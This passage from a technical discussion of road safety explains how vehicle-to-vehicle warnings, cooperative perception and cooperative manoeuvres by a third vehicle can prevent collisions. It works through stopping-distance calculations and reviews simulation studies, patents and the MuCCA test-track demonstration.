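The stopped vehicle hides the emerging car from drivers in the next lane, as the queue does in Shetty and colleagues' left-turn example, so those drivers may see it too late to stop. The emerging driver cannot easily check the lane either, because a driver sits about 2 m behind the front bumper. The front of the car may already be in the next lane before the driver can see along it.

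The helper should therefore not count on either driver to react. Before inviting anyone to cross, it must make sure that every lane the other vehicle will cross is clear, and will stay clear until that vehicle has left it. In each lane, the nearest approaching vehicle must be further away than

v × (r + T)

where v is the approaching vehicle's speed, r is the time the invited driver takes to start moving, and T is the time from then until the rear of the invited car leaves that lane.

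Suppose a car waits at the edge of a main road with two lanes in the same direction, each 3.5 m wide, and a van in the nearer lane stops to let it go. The car is 4 m long, so it must travel 11 m to clear both lanes, which takes 3.3 s at an acceleration of 2 m/s². If its driver needs 2 s to understand the offer and start moving, a car approaching at 15 m/s in the second lane must be at least 80 m away when the van's driver makes the offer. Each further lane increases this distance. If the waiting car is turning left, it also needs a gap in the traffic from the other direction.

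A lane that is clear at first may not stay clear. Stopping the van can itself bring a car into the empty lane, because the driver behind may grow impatient and pull out to pass. A cyclist or motorcyclist can also come up between the lanes. The helper has to keep watching after making the offer, and can do little more than sound the horn to withdraw it.

The helper must also avoid the problem that C had with E. A van that brakes sharply in moving traffic to let another driver cross may cause a rear-end collision before that driver starts to move. Leaving a space is safer when the van is already stopped in a queue, but traffic in the next lane may still be moving. If the van's driver cannot see far enough along that lane, it is safer not to invite the other driver across.

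## Warning a driver of a vehicle it cannot see

When one driver's view is blocked, someone nearby can often see what is coming. In Shetty and colleagues' left-turn example, a queue of oncoming cars hides the next lane from a car turning across it. The drivers in the queue can see that lane in their mirrors, and an automated car in the queue could watch it with its sensors. If the automated car had a radio, it could warn the turning car, the car approaching in the hidden lane, or both.

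Basic V2V messages describe only the sender, so they reveal a hidden car only if that car has a radio. In cooperative perception, vehicles also share what their sensors detect. The car in the queue can then report a car, cyclist or pedestrian that has no radio.

### From one car's sensors to another car's brakes

*AutoCast* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that lets cars share sensor data directly, without roadside equipment. The system repeats the whole process ten times a second. In the left-turn example, it would work as follows.

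The queue car first has to detect the hidden car with its laser scanner, which measures the positions of points on surrounding surfaces. AutoCast divides the road into a fine grid, discards the points that lie on the ground, and treats neighbouring squares that still contain points as one object. AutoCast does not need to identify the object.

The queue car then chooses which objects to report. Every car regularly broadcasts its planned path, so the queue car can test each object in two ways. It traces lines from the turning car's position to check whether something blocks that car's view of the object. It also projects the object's current movement forward to check whether the object could collide with the turning car. The hidden car meets both conditions. Reporting a parked car on the far side of the road, which meets neither, would waste radio time.

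Vehicles have to select what they share because V2V radios are slow. *COOPERNAUT* (Cui, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) measured 2.0 and 7.2 megabits per second for two types of radio on moving vehicles, while sharing raw laser scans in its tests would have required 60 megabits per second. AutoCast sends only the laser points that belong to selected objects. The points for a nearby vehicle take up to 38.4 kilobits, so a radio with a capacity of 10 megabits per second could send the points for about 25 nearby vehicles every tenth of a second.

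All the cars calculate the same transmission schedule from the same broadcasts, so they don't transmit at the same time. The schedule starts with small objects that many cars need, and an object that misses its turn gets a higher priority in the next round.

The queue car measured the hidden car's position relative to itself, so the turning car must next convert that position into its own coordinates, using a map on which both cars know their positions. It then estimates where the hidden car is heading and whether the two cars would reach the same place at the same time. If they would, the turning car changes its plan and stops before the conflict zone.

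Other systems send different data. *CooperDrive* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at a Toyota laboratory that sends only the position, size, direction and speed of each detected object, along with the sender's own position. This takes 0.09 megabits per second. Qiu and colleagues prefer to send the measured points, because the accuracy of a box drawn around an object depends on the detection software. Coopernaut uses a neural network to compress each scan into 128 points with learned descriptions, which takes 5.1 megabits per second. Some newer systems send warnings in ordinary language.

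### What an extra second of warning is worth

In the left-turn example, the oncoming driver first sees the turning car from 12 m before the conflict zone. If a warning arrives w seconds earlier, the driver is a further v × w away at that moment. The condition for stopping in time becomes

v × t + v²/(2a) ≤ 12 m + v × w

The warning effectively shortens the reaction time by w. The table shows the highest speed at which the oncoming driver can still stop, again assuming braking at 4 m/s².

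| Warning before the turning car comes into view | Reaction time 0.7 s | Reaction time 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 mph | 12 mph |
| 0.5 s | 20 mph | 15 mph |
| 1 s | 25 mph | 18 mph |
| 2 s | 36 mph | 27 mph |
| 3 s | 51 mph | 39 mph |

Each extra second adds more than the one before, because a faster car travels farther during the warning. A driver travelling at 30 mph with a reaction time of 1.5 s would need about 2.3 s of warning.

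To give an oncoming driver that much notice, the sender may have to report a turn before it begins, which would require knowing the turning car's plan. Drivers who receive many warnings about turns that never happen may also start to ignore them.

Warning the turning car is usually easier. If the warning comes before the turn, the car waits. Even during the turn, a short warning can be enough. With the oncoming car at 25 mph, neither car in the example could stop if they first saw each other between about 28 and 49 degrees into the turn. If the turn has a radius of 10 m, the turning car covers that stretch in about 0.8 s, so a warning 0.8 s before the other car comes into view would give at least one of them time to stop.

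The lane may be occupied even if the turning car receives no warning. If the turn takes 4 s, a hidden car at 25 mph can travel 45 m before the turning car is clear. The queue car can confirm that the lane is clear only if it can see at least that far along it, so it would have to report how far it can see as well as what it has found.

Radio can also prevent rear-end collisions by warning drivers about a car further ahead. In the earlier line of cars with 12 m gaps, the third car had to brake at about 3.6 m/s² after the first braked at 3 m/s². If a message from the first car reaches both followers at once, they start braking together and the third needs only 2.4 m/s², so braking gets weaker down the line instead of stronger. Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues (2025) study emergency braking on a highway in *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety*. They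 note that radio can reach further than a car's sensors, but that its effect depends heavily on how many vehicles have it.

### Where warnings fail

A short delay does little harm. In CooperDrive, sensing, transmission and planning together took 89 milliseconds on average, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 1.3 m. With a one-second delay, the car would be 15 m from its reported position. The receiver can compensate by moving the reported position forward along the car's path, but this correction fails if the car has just braked or turned, and it becomes less reliable as the delay grows.

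Errors in the sender's position and direction are more serious. A sender that is slightly wrong about which way it is facing will misplace everything it reports, especially distant objects. Qu and colleagues added errors to recorded positions to imitate poor satellite navigation. At the mildest level they tested, the average error was 2.26 m in position and 4.47 degrees in direction. The error in direction alone would shift the reported position of a car 50 m away by 3.9 m sideways, about the width of a lane, so the receiver might place an oncoming car in the wrong lane. Matching the laser scan to a map reduced the errors to 0.52 m and 0.74 degrees. The smaller error in direction would shift the same car by about 0.6 m.

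If two reports give different positions for the same car, the receiver may treat it as two cars. *Fusion or Confusion?* (Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues, 2025) studied these "ghost objects" in more than 1,000 simulations of a busy highway. Inaccurate data produced many ghosts, and some appeared even when the shared data were accurate. Receiving data from more senders also made the estimated positions of nearby vehicles less accurate.

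A false report of a vehicle in the conflict zone could make a car brake hard unnecessarily and risk a rear-end collision, as hard braking does at red-light cameras. Requiring a second report before braking hard would reduce false alarms but would delay the response when only one vehicle can see the danger.

The same simulations suggest that accurate sensors matter more than accurate satellite navigation for finding real vehicles. With noisy sensors, the share of vehicles that the receiver could place to within 5 m fell by 10% to 24%. Increasing the typical satellite error from 0.5 m to 2 m reduced this share by only about 2%. The sensor noise was severe, with a typical position error of about 5 m for a vehicle 100 m away, so the larger drop may exaggerate the problem for modern laser scanners.

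Cui and colleagues' V2V radios lost fewer than 5% of data packets, and AutoCast fills short gaps by extrapolating an object's motion from the last report. This fails if the first report of a hidden car is lost, because the receiver has no earlier report to extrapolate from.

Sometimes no equipped vehicle is close enough to help. *Multi-V2X* (2024) counts the partners, or other equipped vehicles, within 70 m of each equipped car in a simulated town. When 38% of vehicles were equipped, an equipped car had 6.9 partners on average but sometimes none. Once half were equipped, every equipped car had at least one. But a partner within radio range may have the same blocked view as the receiver.

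### Overtaking, left turns and red lights in simulation

Qiu and colleagues tested AutoCast in three situations in which a truck hides another car, which has no radio. In the first, the test car must use the oncoming lane to pass a stopped truck. In the second, it turns left while a truck opposite blocks its view of oncoming traffic. In the third, it drives straight through an intersection while another car, hidden behind a truck waiting to turn, runs the red light from the side.

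Cui and colleagues tested their car in the same three situations. It learned to drive by imitating an expert program that could see everything, whereas AutoCast's car follows a planner with explicit rules. The table shows how often the test car crashed. The AutoCast figures are for light traffic.

| Situation | AutoCast study: no sharing | AutoCast study: sharing | Coopernaut study: no sharing | Coopernaut study: sharing |
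|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | About 5% | 0% | 35.8% | 4.5% |
| Left turn | 16.7% | 0% | 55.6% | 18.1% |
| Red-light violation | 75% | 0% | 51.4% | 17.7% |

Sharing greatly reduced crashes in every case. The two studies share an author and used closely related simulations, so they are not fully independent. The researchers chose speeds and timings that made a collision likely, so the percentages do not show how often such crashes happen on the road.

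Without sharing, crash rates depend on the driving software as well as the blocked view. In the left turn, one car crashed three times as often as the other. Cui and colleagues report that their car without shared data often kept driving towards its destination regardless of what might be hidden. A more careful driver would slow down or edge forward, and would gain less from a warning. The studies show that sharing can help a car that largely ignores blind spots, but they probably overstate the benefit for a cautious one.

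Overtaking without shared data can also end in a deadlock rather than a crash. Without sharing, AutoCast's car passed safely in only 20% of the tests. In about half, it met the oncoming car in the same lane and both stopped, unable to continue. When the oncoming car was travelling at 20 km/h, AutoCast's car had an average of 13.3 s to react with sharing, compared with 0.31 s without. With sharing, it waited for the oncoming car and moved out just after it had passed, sometimes with less than 2 m between them.

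Choosing which objects to send made the largest difference in heavy traffic. Qiu and colleagues compared AutoCast with a version that sent objects in turn, whether or not another vehicle needed them. With ten or more vehicles in range, that version led to crashes, near misses or standstills in about half the tests. AutoCast had no crashes even with 40 vehicles, though it had a few near misses.

Coopernaut crashed more often when it sent more data. A version that shared raw laser points crashed in 26.3% of the left turns, compared with 18.1% for the version that shared compressed messages. Cui and colleagues suspect that compression makes the system less sensitive to position errors. They also had to thin out the raw points to fit them in memory, which may explain some of the difference.

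Both sets of simulations assume that cars know their positions accurately. The Coopernaut tests include lost packets but no transmission delay. Qiu and colleagues replayed their messages over three real radios, which could send the scheduled data in time. With 20 vehicles, however, the channel was full, and data about some objects had to wait for the next round.

### Getting a car to act on a warning

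A warning does not help if the driving software ignores it. Many cooperative systems feed shared data into a neural network and train it to copy an expert driver. *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) argues that such training contains too few examples in which the shared data should change what the car does.

On 97.7% of the 7,158 occasions when the expert braked in simulated training drives, the car could already see the reason. The expert never braked for something ahead that only the roadside sensors could see. A network trained on these drives could copy the expert almost perfectly while ignoring the roadside reports.

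CoSel avoids this problem by keeping the shared data out of the network that plans the drive. The planner uses only the car's own cameras and proposes a range of paths and speeds. A separate program predicts the movements of everything the car or others have detected, and calculates the risk of a collision for each proposal. The car follows the planner's first choice if its predicted risk is no more than 30%. Otherwise it normally takes the closest acceptable alternative, often the same path at a lower speed. Because the system repeats the check every 0.2 s, it can accept a risk as high as 30% and still brake as the danger becomes clearer.

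Li and colleagues tested CoSel on 85 simulated routes. The third agent in this test was a roadside unit, a set of sensors on a pole 12 m ahead of the car, rather than another vehicle. Its height of 7.5 m gave it a better view than a car would have. CoSel had a collision on 32 routes, while four other cooperative methods had collisions on 52, 52, 59 and 64.

Some of CoSel's advantage comes from the safety check itself. The benchmark gives each method a score out of 100, based on how much of each route it completes and how many infractions it commits. The planner alone scored 57.6. Adding the check with only the car's own detections raised this to 62.9, and adding the roadside reports raised it to 70.7. The reports accounted for 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 15.5) of the 13.1-point gain. Li and colleagues ran each method only once, so the ranking could change in a repeat.

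TCP, which receives no shared data, scored 66.7 and beat the other four cooperative methods. It did so partly by driving cautiously, and it got stuck or ran out of time on 41 routes, compared with 18 for CoSel. Its result shows that a car with shared data does not necessarily drive better than one without it.

The next table divides collisions with vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians by where the other party was and whether the test car was moving.

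| Collision | Planner alone | CoSel |
|---|---|---|
| Other party reached the car from behind | 17 | 10 |
| Other party not behind, car almost or fully stopped | 8 | 9 |
| Other party not behind, car moving | 19 | 12 |

The fall from 19 to 12 fits what a warning should do, because the moving car ran into fewer things. The fall from 17 to 10 in collisions from behind does not show whether CoSel reduces rear-end collisions between vehicles, because the published figures also include collisions with a pedestrian. In one of the benchmark's scenarios, a pedestrian runs along the lane behind the car at 3 m/s and catches any car that slows down, which hardly ever happens on a real road. CoSel got stuck less often than the planner alone, which may have given the pedestrian fewer chances to catch up.

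A second test isolates the effect of the roadside reports more clearly. In 72 short scenarios, Li and colleagues removed all pedestrians from the car's cameras and laser scans, so that only the roadside unit could detect them. CoSel's collisions rose only from 17 to 19, but without the roadside unit it collided in 51 scenarios. Collisions for CoDriving, a rival trained on shared data, rose from 19 to 32, which supports the argument that it had not learned to rely on the reports.

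On the 85 routes, the roadside unit often detected a danger before the car did. When the car's own sensors later confirmed the danger, they did so a median of 1.4 s after the first report. In the left-turn example, an extra 1.4 s would raise the highest safe speed from 17 to 29 mph for a driver with a reaction time of 0.7 s. But CoSel's tests assume perfect communication, so the extra time could be shorter in practice.

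### Tests with real vehicles

Qu and colleagues tested CooperDrive with two Toyota minivans at intersections with blocked views. One minivan detected a vehicle that the other could not see and reported it by radio. The receiving minivan used the same planning software with and without the reports.

| Measure | Own sensors only | With shared detections |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.05 s | 6.62 s |
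| Braking needed to avoid a crash | 0.31 m/s² | 0.06 m/s² |
| Shortest distance to the conflict zone | 2.01 m | 4.12 m |
| Planning steps that broke a safety limit | 18% | 2% |

This is stronger evidence than a simulation would give that cars can detect, send and use a warning in time. It provides less evidence that the warning prevents crashes, because the braking figures are far below the 3 m/s² of a comfortable stop. On this measure, even the minivan without shared data was not close to an emergency. Also, only two vehicles were equipped, and one of them had a view of the hazard. In ordinary traffic, there may be no equipped vehicle with that view, or dozens of equipped vehicles competing for the same radio channel.

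National estimates depend on stronger assumptions. In 2014, NHTSA estimated that two V2V warnings could together prevent up to 592,000 crashes and save up to 1,083 lives a year in the United States if every vehicle had the technology. One warns a driver about to enter an intersection that another vehicle is coming from the side. The other warns a driver about to turn left across oncoming traffic. NHTSA proposed in 2017 to require V2V radios in new cars, but withdrew the proposal in 2023.

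The best-known early US trial put V2V equipment in about 2,800 vehicles in Ann Arbor, Michigan, from 2012. It showed that the warnings could work in everyday traffic. But it was too small to establish how many crashes the warnings prevent, because serious crashes are rare and most of the vehicles the participants met had no V2V equipment.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) estimates the added benefit of cooperative perception at one intersection. Its model predicts that if automated driving alone left 7.67 collisions a year, sharing detections would reduce them to 3.32. The model assumes that collisions fall linearly as detection improves. This is doubtful, because detecting one more car in a hidden lane may prevent a crash, whereas detecting one more parked car would not. The paper calls its assumptions strong and the result an initial estimate.

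### Why the equipped share matters so much

If vehicles report only their own positions, both vehicles in an impending collision need a radio for the warning to work. When a share p of vehicles has one, and radios are spread evenly through traffic, the chance that both do is p². With 10% of vehicles equipped, the warning is available in 1% of encounters. If NHTSA's upper estimate of 592,000 prevented crashes fell in proportion, it would drop to fewer than 6,000.

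Cooperative perception makes this limit less severe, because any equipped vehicle with a clear view can report the danger. Suppose four other vehicles can see the hidden car. The driver at risk still needs a receiver, but the report can come from any of those four or from the hidden car itself. The chance that a warning is available is then

p × (1 − (1 − p)⁵)

If every vehicle had at least a simple receiver, the first p would disappear and only the sender would need the full equipment.

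| Share of vehicles with full equipment | Only the two vehicles involved can communicate | Four others can also report | Four others can also report, and every vehicle has a receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4% | 41% |
| 30% | 9% | 25% | 83% |
| 50% | 25% | 48% | 97% |
| 90% | 81% | 90% | Over 99% |

When third vehicles can also send warnings, the benefit grows roughly in proportion to the share of vehicles equipped, p, rather than to p², unless few vehicles are equipped. The main remaining limit is that the driver at risk may have no receiver. On quiet roads there may be no third vehicle, and the benefit is again proportional to p².

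Simulations support this for vehicles that can receive reports. In Mohammadisarab and colleagues' highway simulation, with accurate sensors and 30% of vehicles equipped, an equipped car had information on more than 88% of the vehicles within 300 m. With 50% equipped, it had information on more than 97%.

Results for traffic as a whole look less encouraging. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation*, used recorded traffic from four Chinese cities and from Waymo's public data to score the risk each road user faces from others hidden from them. The score rises when a hidden road user is close and moving fast relative to them, and it builds up for as long as that road user stays hidden. The average score of the tenth of road users at greatest risk was still 65% to 82% of its original value with half the vehicles equipped,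 and 16% to 42% with 90% equipped.

Wang and colleagues conclude that 75% to 90% of vehicles must be equipped for a substantial benefit. This threshold may be high partly because they measured risk among the tenth of road users at highest risk. When 90% of vehicles are equipped, the other 10% still get no warnings and can make up most of that tenth. The average risk across all road users could fall with far fewer equipped vehicles.

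The benefit was far larger when vehicles without full equipment could also receive warnings. In one comparison, based on traffic in Tianjin, the average score of the worst tenth fell by 66% when 75% of vehicles were equipped and shared data only with each other. It fell by 85% when only 25% were equipped but all vehicles could receive their reports. A receiver and a display would cost much less than a full set of sensors, so this may be a quicker way to make warnings useful.

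The calculation assumes that messages arrive instantly and that a driver who receives a warning responds as if they had seen the danger themselves. A human driver must first notice the warning, understand it and decide to trust it. If that takes 1 s longer than recognising a visible car, a warning that arrives 1 s early does not help the driver react any sooner.

Sensors at the intersection can help while few cars have the equipment. In *A Cooperative Perception Environment for Traffic Operations and Control* (2022), a laser scanner in the middle of a simulated intersection detected about 30% of nearby vehicles on its own. When 5% of cars also shared their sensor data, the figure rose to nearly 50%. Unlike a passing car, a roadside unit is always present, but it covers only one intersection, and drivers still need a way to receive its warnings.

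## How a third vehicle can make room

A warning helps a driver only if there is still room to stop or steer clear. If another vehicle is taking up that room, it may be able to prevent the collision by moving in one of four main ways.

| What the helper does | Collision it can prevent | Cost to the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Moves forward in a queue | Rear-end collision between the two cars behind it | Uses up the space ahead, which may include a pedestrian crossing or the conflict zone |
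| Steers aside or changes lane | Rear-end collision with a stopped vehicle, because the approaching car can swerve | Less room on its other side, and some risk of a sideswipe |
| Slows to open a gap in its lane | Rear-end collision or sideswipe when another car changes lane | A few seconds, and a higher risk of being hit from behind |
| Drops back from the car ahead | T-bone collision, because the car ahead can brake fully for a crossing car | Usually less than a second |

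A third vehicle helps by making room only if its move prevents a collision that would otherwise have happened and causes no other crash. A simulation can check this by running the same scene twice, once with the vehicle holding its course and once with it making room. This check isn't possible for events on a real road. For example, InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Detects Crash And Steers Around Car To Reduce Damage* recounts a driver's claim that his car steered around the car ahead as a crash developed behind him. Even if his account is accurate, nobody can know what would have happened if the car had not steered.

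Li and colleagues ran such a comparison for groups of cars in 46 simulated scenarios. Of 175 cars, 8 collided with a vehicle when the cars received each other's messages and 21 did when they did not, a reduction of 7.4 per 100 cars (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 13.9). The messages contained the cars' detections, their plans and the order in which they would go. Because the researchers removed all of these at once, the result does not show how many collisions the cars avoided by making room for each other.

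### Moving forward in a queue

In the earlier rear-end example, car A is travelling at 15 m/s towards car B, which is stopped 30 m ahead. A brakes at 6 m/s² after a reaction time of 1.0 s and hits B at 6.7 m/s. B could prevent the collision by moving forward 3.75 m in time.

Suppose B pulls away at 2 m/s², starting s seconds after the danger becomes visible to A. At a later time t, B has moved (t − s)² metres, and A, which is now braking, has covered 15t − 3(t − 1)² metres. The distance between them is

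gap = 30 + (t − s)² − 15t + 3(t − 1)²

The cars are closest when their speeds match, which happens at t = (21 + 2s)/8. Substituting this into the formula gives

smallest gap = 0.75s² − 5.25s + 5.44

The smallest gap is zero when s is 1.26, so B must start within about 1.25 s. If it starts at the last moment, the bumpers meet 2.9 s after the danger became visible, with both cars travelling at 3.4 m/s. B has moved 2.8 m by then and needs another 0.9 m to stop if it brakes as hard as A. In total, it needs 3.75 m, or about 4 m with a small margin. If B could accelerate at 4 m/s², it could wait until 1.7 s.

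Cars in a queue rarely have 4 m of free space ahead. Suppose another car, C (not the C from the stop-sign example), is standing 2 m in front of B. If B stays where it is, A hits it at 6.7 m/s and pushes it forward almost a metre, which is not far enough to reach C. If B moves up 2 m and stops against C's bumper, A hits it at 4.6 m/s but pushes it into C. On its own, B can make the first collision milder only by causing a second, so C has to move as well to avoid both.

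B should not set off until it has confirmed that C is moving, because otherwise it may run into C. How much time C has therefore depends on how B confirms this.

| How B knows that C is moving | Latest time for C to start |
|---|---|
| A radio message lets both start together | 1.25 s |
| B's software sees C move and responds in 0.5 s | 0.75 s |
| B's human driver sees C move and responds in 1.0 s | 0.25 s |

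Some of this time passes before anyone can tell that A will not stop. From 30 m away, A could stop by braking at 3.75 m/s². It would need its full braking of 6 m/s² only after another 0.75 s without slowing, when it is 18.75 m away. If the cars wait until then, C has half a second left with radio and none without it. If they act earlier, they will sometimes move for a driver who was about to brake anyway.

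C may also be unable to see A, because B is in the way. *Alerting predicted accidents between driverless cars* (Moran and Lasser, 2017), a US patent, describes a car that predicts it will be hit from behind and radios an alert to the car ahead, which can then accelerate. The European Patent Office (2023) records a European grant for the same invention under the same title. An inventor can get a patent without showing that the system prevents crashes in traffic.

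The device in the US patent's claims moves a car to protect that car itself. If C were half a metre ahead of B, the impact would push B into C, so moving C would protect it. At 2 m, C is in no danger, so a device that only protected C would not move it, even though moving it would prevent the collision between A and B.

If C is first in the queue at a red light, it has to cross the stop line to make room. At the stop sign in the earlier example, the path of crossing traffic was only 3 m away, so moving forward 4 m could replace a rear-end collision with a T-bone. At the Maryland intersection that Shetty and colleagues studied, the conflict zone was about 16 m beyond the line, so C could safely move 4 m if no pedestrians were crossing in front of it.

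### Freeing a path to the side

A driver who cannot stop in time may still be able to steer around the obstacle. Suppose a car has to move 2.5 m sideways and can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², first towards the new path and then back to straighten out. The swerve takes about 1.4 s at any speed. At 15 m/s, the car travels 21 m in that time, slightly more than the 19 m it would need to stop if it braked at 6 m/s². At 30 m/s, it travels 42 m, while stopping would take 75 m. Swerving is therefore most useful on fast roads, but it needs free space alongside, and a car in the next lane may have to move over to provide it.

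*System and method for control of an autonomous vehicle* (Mamchuk, Choi and Adam, 2020), a patent assigned to General Motors, describes a car that makes room without leaving its lane. If a vehicle behind is close and approaching fast, the car moves towards whichever side has less space, which leaves a wider gap on the other side. If the vehicle behind is already moving sideways, the car moves the opposite way.

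How much this helps depends on the width of the lane. A car 2 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.75 m on each side. If it moves to one edge, it frees 1.5 m on the other, which is enough for a motorcycle but not for another car. If a car alongside also moves to the far edge of its own lane, the space between them grows to 3 m. A car of the same width could then pass between them with 0.5 m on each side. The car alongside is the third vehicle here, and it moves only 0.75 m.

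The car in front can also avoid being hit by speeding up, if the road ahead is clear. In *A Novel Collision Detection and Avoidance system for Midvehicle* (2021), the threatened car adjusts its speed and its distance from the vehicle behind if nothing is ahead, and follows a curved path to one side if there is also a vehicle ahead.

### Opening a gap and dropping back

A driver whose lane is blocked may need a gap in the next one. *FORESEE* (2026) proposes a model for connected cars in which a car seeks cooperation when it cannot make an intended lane change, for instance because the gap is too small. A car in the other lane can then slow down to let it in.

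If the helper slows at 2 m/s² while the car ahead of it keeps its speed, it takes 3.2 s to open an extra 10 m. By then the helper is travelling 6.3 m/s slower, and the drivers behind it have to slow down too. With short following distances, each may have to brake harder than the one ahead, as in the earlier line of cars. The helper therefore needs to start early and slow gently. In one *FORESEE* simulation, cars took account of traffic speeds up to 500 m ahead, which is about 17 s of driving at 30 m/s.

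The nearest car in the other lane is not always the best one to ask for room. It may have a truck close behind it, for example, while the next car has plenty of space. In *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (2026), a car can ask the nearest follower first and then the ones further back, up to a set limit.

Drivers ordinarily make some room for each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue against having a careful car change lanes only when nobody else has to adjust, because such a car would block traffic. But a driver who has to make room unexpectedly may brake late, so arranging the gap in advance is safer than forcing it.

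Dropping back disrupts the helper even less. In the stop-sign example, car E hit the braking car ahead because it was following at 12 m and needed 15 m. E could have gained the missing 3 m by driving 1 m/s slower for 3 s, which would have delayed it by 0.2 s. Even dropping back to 26 m, the gap that the RSS formula gives for two cars at 15 m/s with the values used earlier, would have delayed E by less than a second.

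With that space behind it, the car ahead can brake fully for someone who runs a red light or a stop sign, without having to weigh a side impact against a rear-end collision. But E has to drop back before the danger appears, and may have to do so repeatedly because other drivers can move into the gap.

### Planning all the paths together

So far, each example has had an obvious helper. In a group of cars, it may be unclear which should move, and one car's movement may require another's. One solution is to plan every path in a single calculation:

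minimise cost₁ + cost₂ + … + costₙ

subject to: distance between cars i and j ≥ d, for every pair and at every moment

A joint planner can penalise hard braking, sharp steering and delay for each car. In the queue example, C gains nothing by moving, but the planner would still move it because A and B cannot satisfy the distance rule otherwise.

The number of distances to check grows quickly with the number of cars. *Parallel Optimization with Hard Safety Constraints for Cooperative Planning* (2023) represents each car by two circles, one at the front and one at the rear. The centres of circles on different cars must be at least one diameter apart, which gives four distances to check for each pair of cars. Five cars form ten pairs, so there are 40 distances to check at every moment of the plan.

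Modelling cars as simple shapes can also make a planner reject a workable escape path. Two circles that cover a car 4 m long and 2 m wide must each be about 2.8 m in diameter. In the earlier example, the centreline of the car in the 3 m space between two others would be 2.5 m from each neighbour's. When the cars were level, their circles would overlap and the planner would reject the path, although the middle car would have half a metre of clear space on each side.

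*A Comparison of Trajectory Planning and Control Frameworks for Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (Viana, Kanchwala and colleagues, 2021) uses rectangles instead. At every moment, another vehicle must be far enough ahead, behind, to the left or to the right. The either-or choice between these four conditions makes the problem slow for a computer to solve.

They compared this method with one that replaces the fixed minimum distance with a penalty that increases as vehicles get closer. In both, each car plans its own path using the paths the others have broadcast. They simulated two cars driving side by side at 36 km/h, with an obstacle in front of one of them. The other car moved over, and the first steered around the obstacle.

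| Method | Usual computing time | Longest computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum distances | 175 to 190 ms | 700 ms |
| Penalty for getting close | About 50 ms | 200 ms |

The planners were meant to update every 50 ms. A car at 36 km/h travels 7 m in 700 ms, and the researchers concluded that the method with fixed distances was too slow for real-time use. The penalty method was faster but did not guarantee avoiding a collision, and one point in an early plan lay inside the obstacle. The simulation assumed that messages arrived instantly, and it included no human drivers.

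Errors in position add another difficulty, because two cars may be too close even when their planned paths are far enough apart. *A Robust Cooperative Vehicle Coordination Framework for Intersection Crossing* (2025) plans for the likely spread of each car's position as well as its expected path. In simulations with fewer than nine vehicles, its collision rate was almost the same as that of the closest competing method, but it was markedly lower with more than nine.

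### Desired and planned paths

Cars that meet by chance have no obvious leader to calculate a joint plan. *Decentralised Cooperative Collision Avoidance with Reference-Free Model Predictive Control* (Wartnaby and Bellan, 2019) describes a way for them to cooperate without one, developed for Multi-Car Collision Avoidance (MuCCA), a UK project to prevent motorway pile-ups.

Each car repeatedly broadcasts two paths. Its planned path is the safest it can find, given the others' current plans. Its desired path is the one it would take if the other cooperating cars made way. Every car strongly avoids the others' planned paths and weakly avoids their desired ones, so it makes room when doing so makes its own path only slightly worse.

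In the simplest simulation, two cars drive side by side at 15 m/s, and one has a stationary vehicle 22 m ahead in its lane. That car would swerve, but its neighbour is in the way, so it plans to brake and broadcasts both its planned path and the swerve it would prefer. The neighbour receives the preferred path and plans to move over. When the first car receives the neighbour's new plan, it changes its own plan from braking to swerving. The exchange takes three updates, typically 40 ms apart. If the neighbour had not moved, the first car would have kept its plan to brake.

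When a third car was alongside on a four-lane road, all three cars moved over. On a three-lane road, the outermost car was already at the edge and could move only slightly, so the car facing the obstacle braked hard. In a harder test with five cars travelling at 8 m/s, one changed lane, which gave two others space to brake and steer, and none of the cars collided.

Several cars may want help at once, so each broadcasts how much it needs it:

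importance = 1 − cost of desired path / cost of planned path

If a car's planned path has a cost of 100 and its desired path would reduce this to 10, its request has an importance of 0.9. If the desired path would reduce the cost only to 90, the importance is 0.1. Other cars give more weight to the first request.

The method failed when two cars in the outer lanes of a three-lane road each faced an obstacle and planned to move into the same gap in the middle. Each car switched to braking in response to the other's plan, and once both planned to brake, both switched back to taking the gap. Starting one car 5 m ahead of the other solved the problem, but smaller differences did not always do so, so the cars needed a way to decide which would go first.

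These simulations show that cars can cooperate without a leader, but not that the cooperation prevented a crash. In the two-car example, braking at the permitted rate of 10 m/s² would stop a car travelling at 15 m/s in about 11 m, half the distance to the obstacle. Wartnaby and Bellan deliberately programmed the cars to favour swerving, and they note that a production version might instead brake hard from further away.

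They also generated random scenes with up to six vehicles to adjust the system's settings. Cooperation rarely offered a better outcome in these scenes. The scenes did not represent real traffic, so they cannot show how often drivers need this kind of help, but they are a reason to doubt that a useful third vehicle is usually available.

### The test-track demonstration

The £4.6 million, 32-month project ended with a demonstration at Bruntingthorpe Proving Ground in Leicestershire. The UK government's *MuCCA* reports that two automated cars cooperated to steer around a stationary car, exchanging radio messages 50 times a second, and describes this as a world first.

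The engineering company Applus+ IDIADA, which led the project, says the stationary vehicles were foam targets. The two cars drove in adjacent lanes and swerved to make space for each other as they avoided the targets. At some starting speeds and positions, they avoided the targets in ways the engineers had not expected, which suggests that the cars were not following a fixed script. Unexpected manoeuvres could also be a problem on public roads, where nearby drivers have to predict what the cars will do.

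Cranfield University, one of the partners, points out that steering around an obstacle also avoids sudden braking, which might cause a rear-end collision. But the demonstration had no following vehicle, so it did not show this.

Applus+ IDIADA's *MuCCA* describes the original plan for a final trial with up to five equipped cars and at least one human-driven car, at high speed in simulated motorway conditions. The demonstration that the government announced had only two equipped cars, and higher speeds and harder scenarios were left for later simulations. The partners had developed software to predict what human drivers would do, but the demonstration did not test cooperation around a real human driver.

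The published accounts also do not compare the result with a run in which the second car held its course, so the demonstration does not show that the second car's help prevented a collision. It does show that real cars can exchange plans and make room for each other quickly enough to steer around an obstacle.

### Whose interests count

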